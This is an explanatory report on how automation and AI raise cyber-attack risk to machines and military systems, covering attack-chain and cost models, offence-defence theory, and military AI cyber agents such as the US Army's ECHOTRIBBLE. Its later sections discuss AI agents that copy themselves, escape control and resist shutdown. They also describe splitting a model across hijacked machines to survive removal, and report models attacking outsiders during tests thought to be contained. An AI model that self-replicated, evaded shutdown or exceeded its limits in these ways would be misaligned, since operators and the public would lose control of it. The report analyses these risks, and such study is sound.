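# Cyber-attack risk from automated machines and AI-enabled military systems

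## Cyber-attacks, automated machines and military AI: the background

A cyber-attack is a deliberate attempt to get into, misuse, damage or shut down someone else's computers. For a long time, those computers mostly held information, and attackers usually read it, changed it or locked its owner out. Computers now also steer cars, open valves, fly drones and pick out objects in military video, so an attack can move things in the physical world. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that does tasks which used to need human intelligence, now does much of the attacker's work.

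This raises three questions. How much do automation and AI increase the number and danger of attacks? How well do the companies that build the strongest AI models protect them from theft and keep them inside the computers where engineers test them? Can governments stop military AI from spreading when so much of it is software? The questions are connected because a model that leaves its developer's control can become part of someone else's cyber-attack or weapon.

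### How an intrusion works

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. *Zero-Day Attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, uses a narrower definition that covers only previously unknown flaws. The wider definition is more useful for machines, because their flaws can stay unfixed long after becoming widely known.

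A cyber-attack involves more than an exploit. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), who worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, divided an intrusion into seven stages. They named this scheme the "intrusion kill chain" after the US military's sequence for hitting a target. A plainer name is "attack chain".

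In a hypothetical case, a fruit company keeps its apples in a large refrigerated warehouse, where automated forklifts move the crates. A rival hires an intruder to get the company's price list before the season's contracts come up.

The intruder starts with *reconnaissance*, spending an evening with the company's website and a trade magazine to find the names of the bookkeeper and the haulage firm she deals with. In *weaponisation*, the intruder packs an exploit and a remote-control program into a harmless-looking haulage invoice. *Delivery* is the email that carries the invoice to her. (Email attachments, websites and USB sticks were the three routes that Lockheed Martin's responders saw most between 2004 and 2010.) *Exploitation* happens when she opens the invoice and a flaw in her document reader lets the intruder's code run. During *installation*, the code is set up to survive a restart.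 In the *command and control* stage, it contacts a computer that the intruder controls, which gives the intruder "hands on the keyboard" inside the company. The intruder can then carry out the *actions on objectives*, in this case looking around for a day or two, finding the price list and copying it out.

The defender can stop an intrusion by breaking any one of these stages, because the intruder needs all of them to work. A mail filter, an up-to-date document reader or a bookkeeper who rings the haulage firm to check would each have protected the price list. Hutchins and his co-authors describe a group that tries three times over seven months. In December the defenders block the delivery and discover a zero-day. In March the attackers repackage the same exploit and send it by a new route, which gets them past the early defences, but they fail at a later stage. By June the defenders have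 protection at nearly every stage. An attacker who wants to keep costs down has to reuse tools, and each reuse gives the defender something to recognise.

Hutchins and colleagues concluded from this that such attackers have no inherent advantage. That seems too strong as a general rule. It assumes that defenders study every failed attempt, which a fruit company probably does not do, and that new tools are expensive, though AI may make them cheap. Some intruders also skip half the chain by logging in with a stolen password.

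### When the target is a machine

If the rival wants to ruin the company instead, the first six stages stay much the same, although getting from the office network to the machines may take a second intrusion. The last stage changes, because the rival now shuts off the cooling so that the apples rot, or stops the forklifts so that the company misses its deliveries. A forklift that moves at the wrong moment can also crush someone.

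Engineers call computers that control physical equipment operational technology. NIST includes industrial controls, building automation and transport systems in this category. Automated machines, which are physical devices that software steers with little or no human input, share the same difficulties. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes how these systems differ from office computers. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while industrial equipment lasts ten to fifteen and sometimes longer, often on operating systems that no longer get fixes. Both the vendor and the operator have to test an update before installing it, and the operator may have to plan the stoppage weeks ahead. Operators may also be unable to restart a faulty component, which is the standard remedy in an office. Safety also comes before security. For example, locking the screen after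 three wrong passwords is sensible on an office computer but dangerous if an operator needs that screen to make an emergency stop.

Such equipment used to run on its own isolated networks. Ordinary internet technology has been replacing those networks, and isolation never gave complete protection. Stuxnet, a program that someone smuggled into Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, wrecked centrifuges by making them spin out of control. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that a program on a computer with no outside connection cannot receive orders. It has to carry its whole plan with it. A program that could work out its own next step would not have that limit, which is one reason AI matters to this kind of attack.

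If a warehouse has forty identical forklifts, a flaw found in one is present in all forty, and in every other warehouse that bought the same model. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017), a paper for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, makes the same point about weapons. Buying from several suppliers limits how far one flaw reaches, but it makes the machines harder to run together. The maker of a connected fleet can repair all of it at once. A weapon that spends weeks out of contact may be impossible to repair during that time, and an adversary has those weeks to study it.

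### What counts as military AI

An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, sensor, vehicle or command tool that needs a trained AI model to work, meaning a program that learned its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by an engineer. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), notes that there is no universally agreed definition of AI. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* that states also differ on what "military" covers, with some including policing, border control and disaster relief and others only the battlefield.

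Autonomy in weapons is much older than trained models. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, trace it to the acoustic homing torpedoes of the Second World War. They also expect most military AI in the near term to do routine work such as logistics and predicting when parts will fail. Three uses matter most for the risk of attack and of spread.

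Weapons that use a trained model to steer or choose targets get most of the public attention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) gives the common description of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. States have argued for years over whether a weapon must do all three to count. India, Japan and Singapore want that requirement because the rules might otherwise cover ordinary guided missiles. Most other states reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" would exclude too many weapons.

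Other software only proposes targets or decisions, and a person acts on them. The best-known example is Project Maven, a US programme that used algorithms to find objects of interest in imagery. An attacker can do harm by misleading the person who relies on the software. *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) describes two ways to do this. Data poisoning means tampering with the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, for instance by mistaking friendly troops for hostile ones. An adversarial input is an image, signal or text made to cause an error while the model is in use, such as drone imagery altered to disguise a missile launcher. Both methods also work on weapons. Neither has a simple fix, because there is no faulty line of code to correct.

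AI agents that operate in networks have no physical body. An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal by itself, and a military one would run through the seven stages of a cyber-attack. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous one. But they identified AI tools for each stage, with the last stage the weakest. Such an agent is "military" mostly because of who runs it and against whom, and a criminal could use the same software.

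### Why a model travels when a missile does not

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers and is very expensive for the largest models, but afterwards anyone with a copy of the file and suitable computers can run the model. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access through its own service. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Some, such as filters and account checks, are part of the service and don't apply to someone who steals the weights. Training the model to refuse harmful requests changes the weights themselves, but further training can undo it. A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them.

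Unlike a missile, an AI model can be stolen without removing the original, so the owner may not notice the theft, and the thief can make more copies. Vignard asked what proliferation means for software that anyone can replicate "nearly instantaneously, at minimal cost". Someone can also reproduce some of a model's abilities without stealing it, by training another model on its outputs. This method, called distillation, requires only access to the service that provides the original model.

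Maas and colleagues name two limits on this, the large computing requirements of advanced AI and the shortage of experts. They add that military espionage has helped states keep up only to a limited degree. But the computing is needed mainly for training, and a thief who wants to run a finished model needs far less. How easily a stolen model can be reused also depends on what it does. A network agent is nearly all software, while a model that guides a drone is of little use without a drone, a camera like the one it was trained for and a munition to drop.

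### Where the concern came from

The United Nations took up computer security and autonomous weapons separately. Russia sponsored the first resolution on information security in 1998, and small closed groups of government experts have discussed it since 2004. Talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with campaigners and scientists present. Few diplomats took part in both. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons also excluded cyber systems. According to people familiar with its drafting, this was because including them would have delayed an urgent document. Vignard argued that the separation hid how the two fields affect each other: autonomous weapons give adversaries a reason to develop cyber-attacks against them, and fast automated systems could trigger each other before a person can intervene.

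*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by 26 authors, came out in February 2018, a year after a workshop at Oxford. It looked about five years ahead and considered only deliberate misuse. It predicted that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent, make some new ones possible, and leave defenders' own AI systems open to attack. It identified no publicly documented attack that had used AI, although 62 per cent of respondents in a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, expected one within a year. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar cited Google's observation that Chinese and Iranian operators had used answers from its Gemini model in live intrusions.

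An attack from the same period shows the harm that can follow when a hacking tool is not kept secure. A government agency had developed an exploit called EternalBlue, which a group called the Shadow Brokers stole and published online. In May 2017 it was used in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had not installed a fix that Microsoft had issued two months earlier. A stolen AI model that can find vulnerabilities could be worse in one respect, because it could go on to look for others, whereas an exploit loses its value as the fix spreads.

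How likely that is, and how bad it would be, depends on evidence of very uneven quality.

| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | Characteristic weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Arguments from costs, incentives and the nature of software | Can establish that a danger is possible, but hardly how likely it is |
| Controlled tests | AI models attack practice targets, such as a cyber range (a simulated network built for testing) | Practice targets are tidier than real networks, as Dubber and Lazar note of hacking contests |
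| Audits | Inspectors examine a weapon system or a developer's security | Inspectors see what the owner lets them see, and often cannot publish it |
| Incident reports | Victims, security firms and AI developers describe real attacks | They choose which cases to publish, and AI's work is hard to tell from human labour, as Brundage and colleagues warned |
| Findings from the battlefield | Wreckage, footage and statements from the warring sides | Both sides have reasons to exaggerate, and footage rarely settles whether a model or a pilot was steering |
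| The history of controls | Past attempts to restrict software and other technologies | There are few cases, and nobody knows what would have happened without the controls |

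## How automation changes the cost and scale of attacks: the theory

Until recently a person had to do or supervise nearly every stage of an intrusion, and few people have the skills. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that this shortage of skilled labour has limited the number of attacks, since there are far more badly defended companies than people able to break into them. Many people with the skills can earn a comfortable living writing software instead, and the risk of arrest deters some of the others. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, describe the same limit in state operations, where a team can study only so many targets and run only so many campaigns at once.

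An AI agent takes over part of the human labour in a cyber-attack. If it is cheap enough to run, it can raise the number of successful attacks even when it is much worse at the job than a person.

### The cost of a success

The simplest model is one line:

*expected successes = budget × chance of success ÷ cost per attempt*

As an illustration, suppose a criminal group has $100,000 to spend on attacks. With a human team, each attempt costs $10,000 in wages and succeeds one time in five, so the group can afford ten attempts and should expect two successes. With an agent, each attempt costs $100 and succeeds one time in a hundred, so the group can afford a thousand attempts and should expect ten successes. The agent is one-twentieth as likely to succeed on each attempt, but it should produce five times as many successes for the same money. Its success rate would have to fall to one in five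 hundred for the two to produce equal results.

On average, each success costs the human team $50,000 and the agent $10,000, so a prize must be worth at least that much to justify an attack. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives the same condition as a formula, in which an attack pays when its benefit, multiplied by the chance that the defender fails to block it, exceeds its cost. Suppose the fruit company would pay $30,000 to get its cooling system back. The human team would expect to collect $6,000 from an attempt that costs $10,000, so it leaves the company alone. The agent would expect to collect $300 from an attempt that costs $100. Cheaper attempts therefore make more companies worth attacking, and Murphy and Stone think that many have been safe until now only because they were not.

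*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further, arguing that an agent's failures and hallucinations hardly hold back an attacker who can try on a massive scale. That seems too strong, because the formula assumes that attempts are independent and targets are unlimited, whereas a thousand attempts on one well-kept server may all fail for the same reason. Each attempt also gives defenders something to recognise, as Hutchins and colleagues observed of reused tools.

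A successful attack may also need human work to turn it into money, such as negotiating a ransom and laundering it. If that work costs $20,000, each success costs $70,000 with the team and $30,000 with the agent. The team then costs a little over twice as much per success as the agent, down from five times as much. However cheap the attempts become, each success will cost at least $20,000 until attackers automate this work too.

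*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer version of the formula, which multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the harm per success. The paper presents nine such models for different kinds of attack, using estimates from human experts and from language models playing experts. In seven of the nine, the AI of the time raised the estimated total risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. The nine experts who worked through one scenario disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. That disagreement is a problem for an argument about scale, which depends mostly on the quantities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

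None of these formulas contains a success rate measured on real, defended networks. Testers have begun to provide the costs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a British government figure of about £65 for a full attempt on a simulated company network.

### One flaw, many machines

The cost model counts intrusions one at a time. That count breaks down when thousands of machines run the same software, because the attacker pays for the exploit once and can use it on all of them:

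*machines harmed = machines sharing the flaw × share still unpatched when the attack comes*

For a zero-day with no fix, the vulnerable share is 100 per cent. Once a fix exists, the share depends on how quickly owners install it and how soon the attack comes. Suppose there are 20,000 forklifts of the same model, and every thirty days half of the remaining owners install the fix. If the attack comes sixty days after the fix is released, a quarter of the fleet, or 5,000 forklifts, is still unpatched. If it comes after three days, 93 per cent is unpatched, or nearly 18,700. Owners install the fix at the same rate in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to the attacker's speed.

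Murphy and Stone expect AI to help attackers exploit a flaw faster once its fix is published, because the fix shows where the flaw was and a model can help turn that information into an exploit. One of them used an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with the public descriptions and the software's change history to produce exploits for several serious flaws within hours.

The formula gives an upper limit because it counts every unpatched machine as one the attacker can reach. It also counts all machines equally, whatever they hold or do. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax patched most of its systems within days of learning of a flaw but missed one old web application, which intruders used to take the records of about 148 million people. For equipment makers, the usual problem is delay. When Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, was discovered in 2014, website owners could update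 quickly. Owners of industrial controls had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its product, and they never got a fix if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this race by assuming that attackers working on a flaw attract more attackers. The defender has to discover the flaw, which then joins a queue of flaws waiting for patches. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and the defender's spare patching capacity (the rate of completed patches minus the rate of new flaws arriving). Speeding up only discovery or only patching helps the defender little once the other is the bottleneck.

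Cosandal and colleagues also found that giving both sides the same proportional boost from AI can tip the system out of control. This can happen because the attackers' growth rate is arrivals minus departures. Suppose, again for illustration, that newcomers add 60 per cent a week to the attackers on a flaw and departures remove 50 per cent, so growth is 10 per cent, while the defender's discovery rate is 20 per cent. Doubling arrivals and discovery raises growth to 70 per cent but discovery to only 40 per cent. If departures double as well, growth is 20 per cent and the defender stays ahead. The runaway result also requires attackers to keep attracting others at the same rate for as long as the flaw is open. In a second version of the model, where interest in a flaw fades, the average stays finite.

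### Why cheaper attacks need not favour the attacker

In the cost model, only the attacker gets cheaper labour, but defenders can use AI too. Scholars of war call the relative ease of attacking and defending the offence-defence balance, and they disagree about which side it favours in computer networks. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments for each side.

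*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) rejects the idea that all of cyberspace has a single offence-defence balance. Slayton instead compares each side's benefits minus its costs in a particular operation between particular adversaries. Complex software contains more flaws, which in principle helps attackers because they need only some of them. A competent organisation can compensate because it has full access to its own systems, can scan them continually and can check software before using it. Slayton attributes most failures of defence to poor management, and attackers' success mainly to their simpler goals.

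Physical damage is harder to achieve. To sabotage Iran's centrifuges with Stuxnet, the attackers had to know how Iranian engineers ran them, and they needed human spies because much of that knowledge was never on a computer. Slayton judges that the operation probably cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. But both sides valued the programme at far more than they spent, so high costs may not deter a determined state.

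Slayton, writing before AI agents, found that skilled labour made up most of the cost of both attack and defence. AI reduces that cost, so her comparison could now shift toward either side. Her point about unwritten knowledge should hold for longer, because an agent in a network can't read what nobody has stored there. But such knowledge protects a one-off plant like Natanz better than a fleet of machines such as forklifts, because an attacker can buy one and take it apart.

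Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides put in more effort. In their model a system contains a fixed number of flaws, N, and both sides search for them. Effort is measured in expected discoveries, A for the attacker and D for the defender. The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed:

*expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N*

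With 100 flaws and equal effort, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender has missed | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

At first, more searching helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later, the defender has found nearly all of them and little remains to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Better AI search tools would have the same effect as more effort. They assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar tools and find the same flaws, the defender does better than in the table, which is why they call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

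The same reasoning applies to some physical weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might eventually fill the airspace around a target, since they can hover and take on several attackers in turn. They doubt that missile defences could do the same, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

Whether the advantage in software shifts towards defenders depends on the number of flaws staying fixed. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves a related result about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts. If there are 1,000 possible attacks and each round of testing has at least a 5 per cent chance of finding any given one, the paper's bound gives a 99 per cent chance of blocking all of them within 231 rounds. This assumes that every repair works and no later update undoes one. If the list of possible attacks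 keeps growing without end, the defender can eventually block each attack and still have some unblocked at every moment. Software that people and AI rewrite every week is more like this second case. A forklift's controller may go ten years without a new feature, so its list of possible attacks is closer to fixed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also treat a flaw as closed once the defender has found it. This is the weaker assumption for fleets, because owners must still install the fixes. In the bottom row of the table, the defender has found all 100 flaws, but a forklift whose owner has installed none of the fixes still has all of them.

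Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, is less hopeful about defensive spending, since attackers can direct their own AI at any defences. The main result concerns organisations with many entry points, such as email, websites and remote logins. If a fixed team of analysts divides its attention equally among ten entry points, and a warning at one doesn't help at the others, the attacker's relative advantage is ten times what it would be with a single entry point. If a warning is half as useful at the other entry points as at its own, the advantage is less than twice as large as with a single entry point. If warnings are fully useful everywhere, the number of entry points makes no difference. This result depends on the team being fixed, a constraint that automated analysis might loosen.

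Companies could also share warnings, but Bono expects too little sharing because each company would bear the cost while most of the benefit went to others. He expects companies to spend too much on their own protection, because some of that spending merely sends the attacker to another company. Bono argues for both effects in words and does not derive them from the model.

### Trailing-edge organisations

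The other company may be what Murphy and Stone call a trailing-edge organisation, one that runs old software, has few security staff and is slow to install fixes. Such organisations are common. A British government survey cited by Murphy and Stone found that 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the past year.

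Murphy and Stone object that theories of the offence-defence balance assume that defenders respond to danger by investing. The table above depends on this assumption, because both sides' efforts rise together in it. If the defender stays at 10 discoveries while the attacker goes from 10 to 100, the number of flaws known only to the attacker rises from 9 to 90, and the balance never shifts towards defence.

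Murphy and Stone describe several ways AI could help such organisations. It can write fixes faster, but many attacks succeed long after a fix exists because nobody has installed it. It can catch mistakes in new code, but most of the code in use is older. Software that keeps an inventory of a company's systems might have found the application that Equifax forgot, but fitting such a tool to each company's mix of equipment takes money and staff. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to build an accurate inventory and automate its patching, and it had not done so by the time of the attack. If many companies wait until they are attacked, they will be competing for the same few specialists.

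This argument is persuasive that attacks will increase, but Murphy and Stone do not estimate by how much. Their conclusion also depends on these organisations remaining slow to install fixes. A small company can improve its security without hiring anyone by renting software from a cloud provider that installs fixes itself, which Murphy and Stone accept is much faster. That is a realistic option for the bookkeeper's computer, but the cold store and the forklifts are harder to replace.

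### When attacks arrive together

Multiplying the number of successful attacks by the average harm treats each attack as a separate event. This is good enough for a stolen price list, but it works badly when other people depend on the victim. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, led to panic buying of petrol across the South, which the alleged attackers said they had not intended. The attacker's income is also a poor guide to harm. The WannaCry ransomware caused more than $4 billion in losses but brought in only about $250,000 in ransom, so a model based on attackers' income would have missed nearly all of the damage.

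Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery, because damage that is easy to repair can still last if new damage keeps arriving. Suppose a region's technicians can restore ten cold stores a week. At five attacks a week, each attacked store is out of action for a few days. At fifteen, the repair queue grows by five stores every week, and owners near the back lose their whole crop to a fault that takes an afternoon to fix. Counting attacks would understate the harm in the second case, putting it at only three times that in the first.

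## Military AI agents that attack networks: the argument for catastrophic risk

Dubber and Lazar consider an AI agent that a military built to attack networks and then lost control of, so that nobody can call it off. Attacks that come faster than anyone can repair the damage would normally have a person behind them who could decide to stop.

Dubber and Lazar call military AI agents that attack networks a catastrophic risk. On the scale they take from the legal scholar Richard Posner, the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, ranks near the bottom. No cyber-attack has done comparable harm. WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, together did more than $14 billion of damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites Dubber and Lazar as departing from the usual view that cyber risks are not catastrophic.

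Their argument has five steps:

1. AI tools can already assist with nearly every stage of an attack, so building a complete agent is mostly a matter of joining them together.
2. States will aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because the threat of cutting these off gives them power over other states.
3. Some states will want an agent that retaliates by itself if their leaders are dead or cut off.
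4. Rivalry will push states to field these agents before they have tested them properly.
5. An agent that copies itself across the internet could survive attempts to shut it down, so a single loss of control could become a worldwide emergency.

The last step makes such an agent different from a stray drone, which runs out of fuel and ammunition. Dubber and Lazar compare a rogue physical weapon to an industrial accident. They also stress that the argument does not depend on AI being more intelligent than people.

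### From separate tools to one agent

Dubber and Lazar imagine an "operations module" that plans the attack and assigns work to specialised modules for research, network access, deception, finding flaws and writing code. In June 2025 they thought the operations module was the missing part, because one that worked reliably on real networks was only "a technical possibility".

That gap has narrowed quickly. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step intrusion from start to finish, and newer models have gone further. In July 2026 the paper still listed long-term planning, keeping track of a task and recovering from errors as weaknesses of the most advanced systems. A single intrusion may not depend much on these abilities, but an agent that has to survive alone for months would.

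### What a state would want from such an agent

States attack infrastructure. Russian operators cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and in 2024 US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had positioned themselves inside the networks of American energy and water companies. Dubber and Lazar infer that any likely military agent will be designed to attack infrastructure. But much of what states do in networks is spying, which requires leaving the target running. A government that keeps hidden access to a power company's network as a threat also wants to choose when to use it, which is a reason to keep the agent under tight control.

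An agent that retaliates by itself is more worrying. Dubber and Lazar call it a "cyber dead hand", after Cold War proposals for automatic nuclear retaliation, and expect it to appeal most to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. A dead hand deters only if the enemy knows about it and believes that it works, but Dubber and Lazar point out, when discussing arms control, that disclosing an exploit destroys its value. They do not resolve this difficulty. A state could announce the agent and keep its methods secret, but the enemy would then have only the state's claim that it works. The agent would also have to identify the attacker, with nobody left to check its conclusion.

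No state is publicly known to have a military AI agent that attacks networks. The nearest published idea is defensive. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018), by a NATO research group, proposed agents that would patrol friendly networks, plan a counter-attack on enemy malware and destroy it. They would do this inside NATO's own computers, which is very different from shutting off another country's water.

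### What the US Army is building

The best public evidence that a state wants an attacking agent comes from the United States. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its adversaries, has a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (The Intercept, 2026) describes the programme, drawing on documents that the command gave to potential contractors. According to the documents, the programme is "primarily focused" on offensive missions, and neutralising a target could mean temporarily disabling it, completely disabling it or deleting it. The agents would move between devices like a computer worm, send back as little as possible and destroy themselves when finished. The Army could preset some triggers for what to attack and where.

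Part of this is public. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, reviewed the website of the innovation centre that helps run the programme. On its event page, the centre asks for a tool that "must operate with minimal human oversight", including on air-gapped systems, which aren't connected to other networks. In an example on slides from June, the software gets onto a laptop, finds an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC on the same network, and makes a copy of itself for each.

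Dubber and Lazar suggested that self-copying might either emerge as an agent's own strategy or come from its designers. In this case, the customer is asking for self-copying. Still, copying from a laptop to three nearby devices is far easier than surviving on the open internet while people try to remove every copy. An agent on an air-gapped network cannot consult a large model in a data centre, so its model has to fit on the machines it reaches, and an iPad has room for only a small one.

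ECHOTRIBBLE was also still a plan in October 2026. Companies had submitted 65 papers, and five had presented their ideas. On 8 October the organisers picked one bid without naming the company, but they had not yet awarded the contract. The slides gave a prototype date of about 23 November, some six months after the start of work, which looks optimistic for a project that had no contract six weeks earlier.

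Self-destruction would be a useful limit if it worked, but operators would have few chances to notice a failure, because the agent is built to report as little as possible. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, told The Intercept about another problem: an agent might reach the right target by a bad route. For example, it might go through an American water utility that the adversary was using as a base, and take the utility down too. The command did not answer the outlet's questions about preventing accidental damage.

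The command already uses agents for a more modest job. In August 2026, DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* described Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten people that the command had created in April. The group had built and trained agents in about 45 days, and 17 units of them were searching the Pentagon's network every day. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the command's head, said that humans were still responsible for all risk. He had avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost.

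By October the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), Eubank said that none of the agents had "strayed" and that the command loosens their constraints as they learn. But a good record on a narrow task inside a friendly network is weak evidence of how an agent would behave with more freedom in a hostile one. Models have already attacked outsiders during tests that their developers thought were contained.

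There are signs of the rivalry that Dubber and Lazar describe. AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, reports that the Army gathered 14 companies at the Pentagon to discuss how it would respond to thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks. One result was Project Griffin, which is meant to produce defensive agents that can respond autonomously in conjunction with a human operator. So fear of other countries' agents is already a reason to build more. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute share some of the concern. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, they describe a "control deficit", meaning that the technology is advancing faster than the means to deploy it responsibly.

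Other parts of the US government are moving the same way. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites reports from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos, an Anthropic model, for offensive operations. In August a presidential memorandum ordered a programme under which private companies could attack foreign cyber-criminals with government oversight, and the memorandum does not exclude AI agents.

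### China, Russia and other states

The public evidence about other countries comes mostly from detected operations and includes little about what their militaries have ordered. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a China-linked group had used its Claude model for a spying campaign with little human input. In August 2026 Taiwan announced an AI-assisted attack on its government and said it suspected China-linked groups. The Israeli company Dream concluded that AI agents had carried out the attack from reconnaissance to data theft. These operations show that attackers linked to China are willing to hand over much of an intrusion to AI. But both operations were thefts of information, so they provide little evidence about whether China is building an agent for sabotage.

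China may not need foreign models for long. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China will match the cyber abilities of American models within a year, if it has not already done so.

The evidence on Russia is older and more limited. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites a 2024 Microsoft finding that a Russian military intelligence unit had used language models to study satellite communications and radar and to help write scripts. Dubber and Lazar cite similar reports of Iranian and North Korean units. In those cases the model was more like a research assistant than an agent. The limited evidence may reflect secrecy more than limited ambition, since the US Army advertises for contractors on a public website and other militaries may not.

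### Could a lost agent keep going?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides autonomous replication into exfiltration (getting the model out to other computers) and adaptation to the conditions there. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises tests from 2025, which found that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many of the component tasks. The testers thought the full ability might arrive within a few model generations, and several generations have appeared since, so the result now offers little reassurance. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still judged AI systems not capable enough for a loss of control, but warned that people could also release a highly autonomous agent on purpose.

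A capable AI model is hard to spread because it is big. WannaCry took up a few hundred kilobytes, which a 100-megabit connection can carry in a fraction of a second. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which the same connection would need almost four and a half hours to carry. Running the model would then require at least three data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

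Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have repeatedly moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies without anyone noticing in time. An agent could put full copies of itself only on idle machines with suitable chips and leave tiny programs elsewhere to fetch the rest. These points explain how an agent could hide the transfer better than they explain how it could hide the computing. Machines that can run a large model are expensive, and most owners watch how theirs are used, so the risk would come from the machines that owners neglect.

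The agent could also split its model among ordinary computers. Suppose the model is in ten parts on ten hijacked machines, each online 90 per cent of the time. The model needs all ten parts to run, but all ten machines are online together only 35 per cent of the time. With three copies of each part, on thirty machines, a full set is available 99 per cent of the time. Splitting the model also slows it down. If each of the ten parts adds a delay of a twentieth of a second, the model needs half a second per word, and 10,000 words of reasoning take 83 minutes. That would be very slow in a fight with a defender but acceptable for an agent that mostly waits.

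Dubber and Lazar acknowledge these delays and call them engineering hurdles. But they overstate the defenders' task when they write that defenders would have to find every fragment. In the example, removing all three copies of any one part stops the model if no complete copy exists elsewhere and the agent has no time to replace the lost copies.

Past outbreaks also ended. The Morris worm of 1988 infected about a tenth of the computers on the internet, and administrators had most of them working again within days. A researcher slowed WannaCry by triggering an off switch in its code, and Microsoft's fix closed the flaw it used. Dubber and Lazar instead see such programs as a warning, because they did enormous damage without any ability to adapt, and an agent that could change its method would not stop when owners fixed one flaw. That is a fair reply, but copies of one model would share its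 faults, so an input that confuses one of them will probably confuse many.

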